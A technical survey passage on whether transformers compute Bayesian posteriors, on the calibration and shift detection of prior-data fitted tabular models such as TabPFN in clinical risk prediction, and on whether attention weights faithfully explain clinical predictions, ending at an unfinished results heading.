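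The posterior predictive probability alone does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, even when it is computed exactly. The predicted probability that a patient responds to a drug can be 0.5 both before any patient has taken it and after 500 of 1,000 patients have responded. More data would improve the estimate of the response rate a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

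The theorem describes the lowest possible average loss, but it does not guarantee that a finite network can represent the best prediction or that training will find it. A network can also do badly on rare tasks without raising its average loss much, and the loss does not constrain its predictions on tasks that never occur in training.

### Bayesian wind tunnels

For most real data, the posterior predictive distribution is unknown, so nobody can check whether a network computes it. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) built tasks called Bayesian wind tunnels, where this distribution can be calculated exactly. Each sequence has a new hidden variable, drawn from a range too large for the network to memorise.

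In the first task, the hidden variable is a bijection, a one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols onto 20 symbols. The network sees $m$ input–output pairs and must predict the output for a new input. The $20-m$ unused symbols are equally likely, so the correct prediction has an entropy of $\log_2(20-m)$ bits. This is 4.32 bits at the start, 3.32 after ten pairs and 1 after eighteen. Each pair lowers the entropy more than the one before, from 0.07 bits for the first to 1 bit for the nineteenth. There are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible mappings, too many to memorize, so the network has to work out which symbols are still unused.

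A transformer with six layers and 2.67 million parameters came within an average of 0.003 bits of the correct entropy over 2,000 test mappings. But a network can match the entropy and still predict the wrong symbols, since an even split between two symbols already used has the same entropy, 1 bit, as an even split between two unused ones. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions. For inputs new to the sequence, they report a KL divergence of 0.0008 nats (one nat is 1.44 bits) and a total variation distance of 0.027, which is half the summed absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance can be at most 0.020 at that KL divergence, so one of the figures must be wrong, though both are small.

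The second task is a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes at random from step to step and can be observed only through noisy symbols, as a patient's condition is observed through test results. There are five states and five symbols, and a header gives the probabilities that govern them, so the network only has to infer the state. A nine-layer transformer trained on 20-step sequences had an entropy error of 0.000075 bits at that length and 0.029 bits at 50 steps. A variant without attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at 20 steps but 1.79 bits at 50. The maximum entropy for five states is 2.32 bits.

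On a third task, linear regression with three unknown coefficients, the transformer matched the exact answer less closely. Its KL divergence from that answer was 0.034 nats, compared with 0.22 nats for a feedforward network of similar size.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the transformer with Mamba, an LSTM, and a plain feedforward network. Mamba is a recurrent design that uses each input to determine what to keep in its running state. The LSTM is an older recurrent network, and the feedforward network receives the whole sequence at once. The team also added a recall task, in which the network must return the item paired with a given cue.

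| Network | Bijection, entropy error (bits) | Hidden Markov model, entropy error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

Attention is sufficient for these tasks but not always necessary. The LSTM does about as well as the transformer on bijections, and Mamba does better than the transformer on the hidden Markov model. The transformer's error in this comparison is 0.049 bits, about 650 times that of the separately tuned transformer, so the near-perfect figure depends heavily on the set-up.

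### What the weights hold and what the values hold

In the bijection task, the first layer gives different symbols keys that are nearly perpendicular, so a query can match one symbol without matching the others. In deeper layers, queries align increasingly with the keys of symbols that are still possible, so the attention weights reflect which symbols the evidence has ruled out.

The amount of uncertainty is easier to see in the attention outputs, which are weighted sums of value vectors. When Agarwal and colleagues projected these outputs onto their main directions of variation, the points lay along a smooth curve ordered by the correct entropy. This curve formed late in training. Between steps 100,000 and 150,000, the low-entropy cases, which had been bunched together, spread out along the curve and the entropy errors late in the sequence shrank, even though the attention weights hardly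 changed.

A companion paper on training suggests why the two parts develop differently. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive how the loss $L$ changes with each attention score:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=a_j\Big(b_j-\sum_l a_l b_l\Big),$$

where $b_j$ is the rate at which extra weight on input $j$ would raise the loss. Training lowers the scores of inputs that are worse than the weighted average and raises the scores of better ones. Meanwhile, each value vector moves to reduce the errors of the queries that use it, in proportion to their weights on it. Values can go on improving after the weights have settled.

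Agarwal and colleagues compare this process to expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between assigning data points to clusters and moving the cluster centres. They present the comparison as an analogy and do not derive a common objective that both steps improve.

The evidence is weaker for language models. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) gave several models up to eight words labelled positive or negative and asked them to label another word. They calculated the correct uncertainty with a simple probability model. The average entropy error was 0.23 bits for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.31 to 0.44 for three other models and 0.59 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. These errors are large, because the entropy of a question with two possible answers cannot exceed 1 bit.

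In all the models except DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the main direction of variation in the last layer followed the correct entropy, with correlations of about 0.65 to 0.80. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses its keys and values, the correlation was 0.03. When the researchers removed this direction from five layers of Pythia-410M, the model's calibration changed by less than 1%. An observer could therefore read uncertainty from the direction, but it does not appear to produce the model's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues do not claim that language models compute true posteriors for ordinary text.

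### Uncertainty about the task, not about the network

All three papers state that "Bayesian" refers to a hidden variable in the task, such as the mapping or the current state, and not to the network's weights. Each transformer has a single set of weights, whereas Bayesian layers try to provide a distribution over the different networks that would fit the training data.

Such a network also cannot account for the possibility that the assumptions behind its training tasks are wrong. Suppose the bijection network receives a sequence in which different inputs may share an output, and the first ten outputs happen to differ. All 20 symbols are then equally likely to come next. A network that has learned its training task perfectly still spreads its prediction over the ten unused symbols, which would be correct for a bijection. It gives almost no probability to the ten already used, even though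 one of those comes next half the time.

### Prior-data fitted networks

Müller and colleagues introduced prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which apply the theorem in practice. In 2022, Hollmann and colleagues developed TabPFN, a PFN for tabular data.

The developers first write a program that generates synthetic tables. For each table, the program draws a random rule connecting the columns to an outcome, often from a made-up system of causes and effects, and produces rows that follow the rule. The developers then give a transformer some of the rows with their outcomes and train it, using a cross-entropy loss, to predict the outcomes of the others. They repeat this over millions of tables. In the terms of the theorem, $\theta$ is the rule behind a table, and the distribution from which the program draws rules is the prior. *Position* (2025), which argues for this approach, points out that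 developers need to do this training only once for each prior.

A hospital can then enter the records of past patients and their outcomes as context, add a new patient's record, and receive a probability in a single pass, without fitting a model. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a recent version, lists medical applications that include tuberculosis treatment outcomes, gestational diabetes and blood concentrations of the antibiotic vancomycin.

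*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) divides the error of such a model into three parts. Prior error arises when real tables differ from the invented ones. Context error arises because a limited number of rows leaves the rule uncertain, even for an exact Bayesian calculation. Amortization error is the network's failure to match that calculation, and it equals the average KL divergence in the proof above.

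Hülskamp and colleagues measured amortization error by training a network on tables with realistic columns and a simpler rule for the outcomes, then comparing it with a slow sampling method that approximates the exact answer. The network did almost as well as the sampling method, and the gap was mostly at table sizes that were rare in training. Separately trained PFNs also gave different predictions in some cases, even when the models were larger. Averaging their predictions removes the part of the error that differs between models, but comparing them cannot detect an error that all the models share.

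Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, argues that there is no reason to expect a PFN to behave like a Bayesian model on tables larger than those in its training. The first TabPFN was trained on tables of up to about 1,000 rows, yet its predictions kept improving on larger ones. Nagler's explanation for this improvement is not Bayesian. As a table grows, each row has less effect on the prediction, and the random part of the error shrinks. The systematic part disappears only if the model relies increasingly on rows close to the new case, which the transformer design does not ensure.

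Wakayama and Suzuki's *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) studies networks that, like PFNs, learn from examples in their context. It splits the error into the gap from the Bayesian prediction and the uncertainty that remains in that prediction. The bound on the gap grows in proportion to the distance between the training inputs and the new inputs. The proof uses squared error and a simplified transformer that gives every example the same attention weight, so such a network can approach the Bayesian prediction even though its attention weights carry no information.

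The prior can also cause less obvious problems. The usual theory assumes that the distribution of the features is independent of the rule for the outcome. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) shows that common priors break this assumption, so the new patient's features also change the probabilities the model assigns to possible rules. The effect fades as the data narrow down the rule. But when no rule in the prior fits the real data, the model may fit the features better by fitting the outcomes worse. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) finds a related distortion in estimates of treatment effects.

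### Calibration on clinical tables

TabPFN often does well on standard calibration measures. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) applied it to features extracted by other networks, and TabPFN had the best average rank on log loss and expected calibration error. The most informative test for clinical use is *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026). Ebrahim registered the analysis in advance and simulated patients whose true risks were known, so calibration did not have to be estimated from noisy outcomes. The study compared TabPFN-3.5 and two similar models, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with a penalised logistic regression designed for data with few events.

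The main question was how often a model developed on one sample of patients gave risks that were right on average and neither too extreme nor too cautious. With 3,000 patients, the shares of samples that met this standard were:

| Event rate | Logistic regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35–50% | 1–3% |
| 10% | 63–78% | 8–13% |
| 30% | 75–83% | 29–39% |

TabPFN-3.5 was thus about as reliable as logistic regression, and neither was reliable when events were rare. The pretrained models helped most in small samples. With 200 patients and a 10% event rate, logistic regression predicted risks that were clearly too extreme, with a calibration slope of about 0.73, where 1 is ideal. TabPFN-3.5 predicted risks that were slightly too moderate.

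Much of TabICLv2's poor result appears to come from its developers' choice to divide the output scores by a temperature of 0.9, which makes every prediction more extreme. When Ebrahim changed the temperature to 1.0, the share of samples that met the standard at a 10% event rate rose from 8–13% to 62–71%.

Every model failed when the event rate differed between the development data and the new patients. In an exploratory analysis of a stroke trial, 80% of the British patients used for development had died or become dependent after six months, compared with 55% of patients elsewhere. In sepsis records, the death rate rose from 4.9% in the development data to 19% in the new patients. These changes are about −1.2 and 1.5 on the log-odds scale, and the models' average errors were about the same size, so their predictions in effect still reflected the old event rate.

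Bayesian reasoning from the model's own prior gives no protection here. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) explains that the context rows and the new rows in the invented tables come from the same process, so the network learned to expect them to match. Local data can correct much of the error. After Ebrahim refitted the overall level and spread of the predictions on 500 local patients, the average gap between predicted and observed risk in the stroke data fell from 0.20–0.22 to 0.014–0.023. The correction worked less well with 100 local patients.

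A hospital without local outcome data would need another way to detect a fall in a model's accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues tested detectors on batches of 128 unlabelled cases, set to raise an alarm on 5% of unshifted batches. On heart-disease data from different hospitals, accuracy had fallen by 15.6 percentage points. On diabetes readmissions, the patients had changed but accuracy had not fallen, so a good detector would not raise an alarm. Their own method, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the network to change its predictions on the new batch while keeping those on known patients correct. The easier this is, the less the batch resembles the known patients.

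| Detector | Alarms on heart disease (accuracy fell) | False alarms on diabetes readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| CALD | 71% | 92–100% |
| Entropy of the model's predictions | 77% | 39% |
| Distance from the development data (Mahalanobis) | 100% | 100% |

Over all 14 datasets, CALD had the best balance between raising alarms and staying silent, but the simple entropy score did better on these two clinical tables. Entropy also raised a false alarm on every batch of census data for which accuracy had risen. Each alarm applies to a whole batch, so a doctor cannot use it to identify which of the 128 patients has an unreliable prediction.

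## Different attention weights behind the same prediction

Very different attention weights can lead to the same prediction. A display of one patient's weights then shows only one of many allocations that fit the predicted risk. For a record $x$ with allocation $a$ and prediction $f(x,a)$, uncertainty about the allocation is the size of the set

$$\{a' : |f(x,a')-f(x,a)|\le\varepsilon\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a difference in risk too small to matter, such as one percentage point.

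Creatinine and urea are blood values that both rise when the kidneys fail. Suppose each has a value of 2.0 inside an attention layer and temperature has a value of −1.0. With weights of 0.6 for creatinine, 0.3 for urea and 0.1 for temperature, the output is 1.7, and the final step used earlier (subtract 2, then apply the logistic function) gives a risk of 43%. The risk stays at 43% if the weights of creatinine and urea are swapped, or if their combined weight of 0.9 is divided between them in any other way.

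Uncertainty about the outcome is separate from uncertainty about the attention weights. The 43% describes the patient's chances however the model divides the weight. A record with a single measurement allows only one allocation, a weight of 1, but the predicted risk can still be 50%.

The division of attention between urea and creatinine matters when the two tests disagree. Dehydration, for example, can raise urea while creatinine stays near normal. If creatinine's value drops to 0, the original weights give a risk of 18% and the swapped weights give 29%. Two models that give the same risk for every ordinary kidney patient can therefore give different risks for a dehydrated patient.

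### The case against attention as explanation

Many papers, including the one on RETAIN, had presented attention weights as showing how a model reaches its predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this in *Attention is not Explanation* and started a dispute that continues today. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction.

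The main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text forwards and backwards, with an attention layer over its internal states. Two of the tasks used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. One was to detect whether a summary carried the diagnosis code for diabetes, and the other was to tell chronic from acute anemia.

The first test compared the attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores. A gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input, and a leave-one-out score is the change in the prediction after deleting the word. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, and at 0.4 about 70% of word pairs are in the same order. The table gives a separate average for each class where the two classes differed.

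| Task | BiLSTM, gradients | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Word-by-word model, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.38 and 0.47 | 0.38 and 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia | 0.42 and 0.43 | 0.42 and 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30 and 0.31 | 0.65 and 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08 and 0.13 | 0.05 and 0.14 | 0.65 and 0.66 |

The model in the last column processes each word separately, so a weight on a word applies only to that word. In a BiLSTM, the state at each position also contains information from the surrounding text, which a heat map that colours the word doesn't show.

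Long texts contain many irrelevant words, whose arbitrary ranking may lower τ. Jain and Wallace concede this, but gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed better with each other than with attention, despite the same noise. Neely and colleagues raised a more basic objection, summarised in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023). They found little agreement among a range of importance measures and argued that agreement is a poor test anyway, since it assumes that one of the measures is nearly right.

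The second test left the trained network alone and changed only the weights. Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction, which was often small even when one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for the most different allocation that kept the prediction almost the same:

$$\max_{a'}\ \text{JSD}(a',a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{TVD}\big(f(x,a'),f(x,a)\big)\le 0.01 .$$

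The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical attention weights and 0.69 for weights that do not overlap. For a yes-or-no prediction, the total variation distance (TVD) is the difference in probability. For many texts, the search found attention weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to 0.69. In one negative film review, it moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the predicted chance that the review was positive stayed at 0.01.

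Diabetes was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, altering the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in those summaries are nearly conclusive. When it predicted no diabetes, the search easily found very different weights that gave the same prediction, as one might expect where no particular word shows that a disease is absent.

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) extended the tests to readmission, death within a year, complications of hip and knee surgery, and the classification of acute conditions. Attention raised the recurrent network's AUROC by 0.08 to 0.13, matching logistic regression on word counts. The team then replaced the learned weights with weights computed from the logistic regression's coefficients. AUROC fell by at most 0.05, and for knee surgery it rose from 0.79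 to 0.81. The two sets of weights often differed considerably, so a doctor would often have seen different heat maps beside much the same predicted risk.

### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but disputed the conclusion drawn from the altered weights. A network computes its attention weights with components that are trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed those components and chose new weights for each text separately, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Alternative weights were also easy to find, because the average film review has 179 words and the prediction is a single number, which many different weighted averages can produce. Finally, finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

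Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In the simplest, they gave every word the same attention weight and retrained the model. On the two news tasks this lowered F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by less than 0.01. They dropped both tasks, arguing that attention weights cannot explain a model that does not need them. One was the hockey and baseball task, which had the lowest correlations in the table above.

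Next they measured how much the attention weights vary without an adversary by training eight models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters and the order of the training data. The weights barely varied on short film-review sentences (the SST dataset) but varied widely on summaries for patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial results on those summaries less surprising. Because the weights there depend partly on chance, this finding does not make the heat maps any more useful to a doctor.

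For a fairer adversary, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole network to copy the base model's predictions with different weights. For each text its loss was

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b),$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction, $\alpha$ the allocation, $a$ the adversary and $b$ the base model. A larger $\lambda$ rewards more distant weights. On the diabetes task, one adversary reached an average JSD of 0.41 while its predictions differed from the base model's by 1.5 percentage points on average, and its F1 matched the base model's 0.775. Another reached 0.65, but its F1 fell to 0.69. For IMDB reviews, a JSD of 0.62 cost almost nothing. So trained alternatives do exist, but they are less extreme than the ones found text by text.

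The last test used the weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this network too. The table gives F1 scores, with the adversary trained at $\lambda=0.001$.

| Model | Diabetes | Anemia | IMDB | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 |
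| Adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.905 | 0.815 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Simple network, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Simple network, BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Simple network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights usually worked poorly, and on both film-review tasks they were worse than equal weights. Ordinary training therefore does put weight on words that are informative about the label, but this does not show which words the BiLSTM used. An adversary can put its weight on "was" because the BiLSTM's state at that position holds information from the neighbouring words, which a network without context cannot use.

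### Plausible and faithful explanations

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "explanation". A faithful explanation identifies the inputs that drive the model's prediction. A plausible one gives reasons that a person finds sensible, whether or not the model relied on them. Jain and Wallace's argument relies on the faithful sense, and they add that a faithful explanation should not have very different alternatives. Their results show that the prediction does not determine the weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights are not arbitrary and can still serve as plausible explanations. They largely agree with Jain and Wallace about faithfulness, and they warn against treating attention as the only correct explanation of a prediction.

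A clinician deciding whether to trust a predicted risk needs a faithful explanation, because a model that relies on an artefact can still produce a sensible-looking heat map. Even a plausible explanation is hard to produce. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each classified 200 research articles with the help of a transformer. They rated its predicted probability above 4 out of 5 for helpfulness. For systematic reviews, they rated the attention highlights 2.58 when the display shaded the background of the words and 1.75 when it drew bars under them, although the weights came from the same model.

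In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) asked the narrower question of whether attention weights identify the internal states that carry the most information about the model's output. In a BiLSTM with Bahdanau et al.'s additive attention, the weights generally identified those states, except when the weights were nearly equal. This fits both sides' results, because a weight can reflect how informative a state is without reflecting how informative the word at that position is.

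### Retraining the same model

Differences between random seeds are the most practical form of uncertainty about how attention is allocated, because they arise without an adversary. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained each model with ten seeds on much the same datasets. On average, 40–60% of the most important words differed from one seed to another, and the diabetes summaries were among the least stable. Gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, varied similarly. The instability therefore comes at least partly from the trained networks, and changing the explanation method does not remove it.

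Averaging the network's parameters over the course of training made the attention weights more consistent, though consistent weights can still be wrong. It also reduced the standard deviation of one diabetes model's accuracy from 2.26 to 0.25 percentage points, but its mean accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.9%.

Transformers have the same problem. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) reports that heads in the middle layers change most when a language model is retrained, while the running vector shared by the layers is much more stable. Weight decay, which shrinks parameters during training, makes the heads more consistent. There is less evidence in medicine. *Interpretable high-order knowledge graph neural network for predicting synthetic lethality* studies gene pairs whose joint loss kills a cancer cell. It found unstable attention weights over three seeds but examined only one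 pair. A Korean diabetes study, discussed in the next section, measures consistency across subsets of the data. Hospitals could copy the design of *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026), which fine-tunes 200 models, keeps those of equivalent accuracy and compares their explanations only on texts where all of them predict the same label.

### Recent tests on clinical models

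*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still gives non-uniqueness as the main objection to attention maps. Most recent clinical studies test whether removing the inputs with the largest weights changes the prediction, which is easier to measure than non-uniqueness. The results vary with the model and with how the weights are processed.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, predicted death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis from hospital records. They tested a method that multiplies attention weights by gradients to account for how each weight affects the output. It beat random highlighting in all six combinations of model and task, and beat integrated gradients, a slower method that uses no attention weights, in four. These results support combining attention with gradients, but the study did not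 score raw attention weights. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, included the models' own attention as a baseline on intensive-care data. Their method, which extracts recurring clinical patterns from a model's internal states, was more faithful than every baseline on four of five models.

*CVTA* (2026) presents a model for irregularly timed measurements and concludes from a test that the model's attention weights are faithful. The test sets the weights of the three most attended variables to zero, rescales the rest, and compares the added error with the error added by doing the same to the three least attended. The result shows that the model uses the most attended variables, but very different weights might still give the same prediction.

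For images, the result depends partly on how regions are removed. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) deleted patches of breast MRI scans in order of importance and measured the area under the model's confidence curve. A lower area means the map was better at identifying influential patches. When they blocked patches inside the attention calculation, last-layer attention scored 0.407, random order 0.512, and the best gradient-based methods 0.336. Unlike attention, those methods can explain one diagnosis at a time, and most of their advantage disappeared when the team averaged their maps over all diagnoses. When the team painted patches black, even the best method (0.346) hardly differed from random order (0.355), probably because the black patches were unlike anything in the training data.

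The worst results come from models that answer questions about chest X-rays. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) hid each of 256 image patches in turn and measured how much the answer's margin fell. In versions of Google's MedGemma, the correlation between this drop and the attention weights was between −0.05 and −0.17, so the models attended slightly less to the patches that supported their answers. On a second dataset, the correlation was about +0.06. Attention sinks on empty background may partly explain these low correlations. LLaVA-RAD had a correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time.

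### What a clinician can infer from one heat map

A bright cell in a heat map means that this trained network gave that position a large share of the attention weight in the layers shown, which is a reason to check the measurement. If a clinician finds that the sensor had slipped, they can correct the reading and run the model again to see whether the error affected the predicted risk.

An attention map alone does not show that a highlighted measurement raised the predicted risk, that the prediction would change without it, or that the same model trained with another seed would highlight it. A measurement with a dark cell may still have affected the prediction, because information from it may have passed through another position.

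Deleting one measurement at a time can also mislead when two measurements can replace each other. In the kidney example, if the scores stay the same and softmax redistributes the weight, removing creatinine lowers the predicted risk from 43% to 32%, and removing urea lowers it to 39%, but removing both lowers it to 5%. A clinician who wants to know how much the prediction depends on kidney function has to remove both together.

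## Giving each attention weight its own learned noise

Retraining a model can change the attention weights in its heat map, so a clinician would like to know which weights are reliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method to estimate this for each patient. The method, called uncertainty-aware attention, computes a mean and a variance for every attention score from the patient's record. A blood pressure reading can then receive equally large weights in two patients, but with more noise in one than in the other.

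### The argument from misplaced weights

Heo and colleagues observe that attention is trained only by comparing the final prediction with the patient's outcome. The training data does not label which measurements deserved weight, so the network may put the weights in the wrong places and still fit the data. A standard attention weight is also a single number, which does not show whether it is well placed. Since a clinical model has to recognise when its prediction is unsafe, they conclude that each weight needs its own estimate of uncertainty and that the model should use this estimate when it predicts.

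They consider the problem milder in translation and image captioning, where a reader can usually see which word or image region an output came from. Measurements in a patient record are noisy, and few correspond one to one with an outcome.

The premises are reasonable, and the retraining experiments described earlier support them. But the conclusion also assumes that a network can learn which of its weights are doubtful from final outcomes alone. If it cannot learn from those outcomes which measurement mattered, it may also be unable to learn how doubtful each weight is. Heo and colleagues train the variances on the same outcomes as the weights, so only experiments can show whether the variances measure that doubt.

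### Attention over visits and over variables

The method builds on RETAIN, the heart-failure model described at the start. For each visit $j$, its two recurrent networks produce the vectors $g_j$ and $h_j$, from which the model computes

$$\alpha=\text{softmax}(e),\quad e_j=w_\alpha\cdot g_j+b_\alpha,\qquad \beta_j=\tanh(d_j),\quad d_j=W_\beta h_j+b_\beta .$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the weight of visit $j$, and $\beta_j$ holds a multiplier for each entry of the visit vector $v_j$. The multipliers lie between −1 and 1 and, unlike the weights, have no fixed sum and can reverse an entry's effect. The risk is the logistic function of $w\cdot c+b$, with $c=\sum_j\alpha_j\,\beta_j\odot v_j$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

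Each visit vector is a linear function of the visit's codes or measurements, $v_j=W_{\text{emb}}x_j$. This makes it possible to split the log-odds of the outcome into one contribution per variable and visit:

$$\text{contribution of } x_{j,k}=\alpha_j\; w\cdot\big(\beta_j\odot W_{\text{emb}}[:,k]\big)\;x_{j,k}.$$

The contributions and the constant $b$ add up exactly to the log-odds. The formula holds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed, but both depend on other visits, so deleting one code changes the contributions of others.

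Choi and colleagues found that this transparency barely reduced accuracy. RETAIN had an AUROC of 0.8705 for predicting heart failure, compared with 0.8706 for an ordinary two-layer recurrent network and 0.79 for logistic regression on code counts.

### Why strength and doubt need separate numbers

Xu and colleagues used random attention weights in 2015 to caption images. In their "hard" attention, the model draws each weight at random as 1 (attend) or 0 (ignore). If the probability of a 1 is $\mu$, the weight's variance is $\mu(1-\mu)$.

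The mean of such a Bernoulli weight determines its variance, so the model cannot set the two separately. At $\mu=0.5$ the variance is 0.25, the largest possible, and at $\mu=0.95$ it is about 0.05. A model with these weights cannot represent a lactate reading that reliably deserves moderate weight, or a dominant weight that rests on weak evidence. A Gaussian score removes this restriction because its mean and variance can be set separately.

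Heo and colleagues also object to noise that has the same variance for every patient, because a variable may be informative in one record and misleading in another. The most useful comparison in the paper is between their version and one with shared variances.

### From noisy scores to a prediction

For each score, the network computes a mean $\mu(x)$ and a log variance from the same recurrent output, with separate parameters for the two. It then draws

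$$z=\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,1),$$

and passes $z$ through softmax for a visit weight or through tanh for a multiplier. Because the random part $\epsilon$ does not depend on the parameters, training can adjust $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by ordinary gradient descent. Dropout stays on as well, as in Monte Carlo dropout. The model repeats the whole calculation $S$ times and averages the predicted probabilities:

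$$p(y\mid x)\approx\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p\big(y\mid x,z^{(s)}\big).$$

Heo and colleagues intend dropout to represent epistemic uncertainty about the network's parameters and $\sigma(x)$ to represent noise in the data that differs from patient to patient. A variant called UA+ also learns noise for the final output, as Kendall and Gal did in computer vision.

Noise is supposed to reduce the influence of doubtful inputs, and it does so for the multipliers. For example, tanh turns a multiplier's mean score of 0.5 into 0.46. With a standard deviation of 1, draws one standard deviation below and above the mean give −0.46 and 0.91, which average 0.22, so the noise roughly halves the typical influence of that entry.

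For visit weights, the effect can be the opposite. If ten visits all have a score of 0, each gets 10% of the weight. If one of the scores instead alternates between −1 and 1, that visit's weight alternates between 4% and 23% and averages about 14%. The average rises because, when a weight is small, softmax increases it more for a higher score than it decreases it for an equally lower score.

### What keeps the learned noise from vanishing

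The training objective comes from variational inference, which replaces a posterior distribution that nobody can compute with a simpler distribution $q$. For the scores $Z$ and the network parameters $\omega$, it maximises

$$\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(Y\mid X,Z,\omega)\big]-\text{KL}\big[q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big]-\text{KL}\big[q(Z\mid X,\omega)\,\|\,p_\theta(Z\mid X,\omega)\big].$$

The first term measures how well the model fits the outcomes. The second keeps the parameters close to their prior, and with dropout it reduces to weight decay. The third would penalise noisy scores that stray from a prior, but it is zero because Heo and colleagues set $q$ for the scores equal to the model's own distribution $p_\theta$. This leaves the fit, averaged over random draws, and weight decay.

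This leaves no term that favours noise. For any one record, the fit is an average over draws of the scores, and an average cannot exceed its largest member, so some fixed set of scores would fit at least as well. This holds even if the outcome is partly random, since one can average over the possible outcomes before comparing the scores. A sufficiently flexible network could therefore reach the best fit with every variance at zero.

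In a small example, a model either gives a patient log-odds of death of 1 or draws the log-odds from 0 and 2 with equal probability. Higher values in the table are better.

| Log-probability of the outcome | Patient dies | Patient survives |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed log-odds of 1 | −0.31 | −1.31 |
| Draws of 0 and 2, averaging the logarithms | −0.41 | −1.41 |
| Draws of 0 and 2, averaging the probabilities first | −0.37 | −1.17 |

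The second row shows the training objective, under which noise raises the loss by 0.10 whatever happens to the patient. Under the third row's rule, noise would lower the loss whenever the model gave the wrong outcome the higher probability, so a model could learn to be noisy where it is often wrong. Heo and colleagues average the probabilities during testing but not during training.

In practice, several things can keep the variances above zero. Weight decay may be one, since it pulls the parameters behind the log variance toward zero, and a log variance of zero means a variance of one. A real network also has limited flexibility, and training stops before it reaches the optimum. If a variable hardly affects the prediction, noise in its score barely increases the loss, so training does little to remove it. A large variance may therefore mean that noise at that point has little effect on the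 fit, rather than that there is little evidence for the weight.

*Uncertainty-Aware Foundation Models for Clinical Data* (2026) deals with the problem directly, for a learned variance in the representation of a patient. It adds the penalty

$$\max(0,\sigma_{\min}-\sigma(x))+\max(0,\sigma(x)-\sigma_{\max}),$$

which sets a floor and a ceiling. The floor prevents the variance from vanishing, though it cannot make the variance larger for the right patients.

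### Results on six clinical tasks

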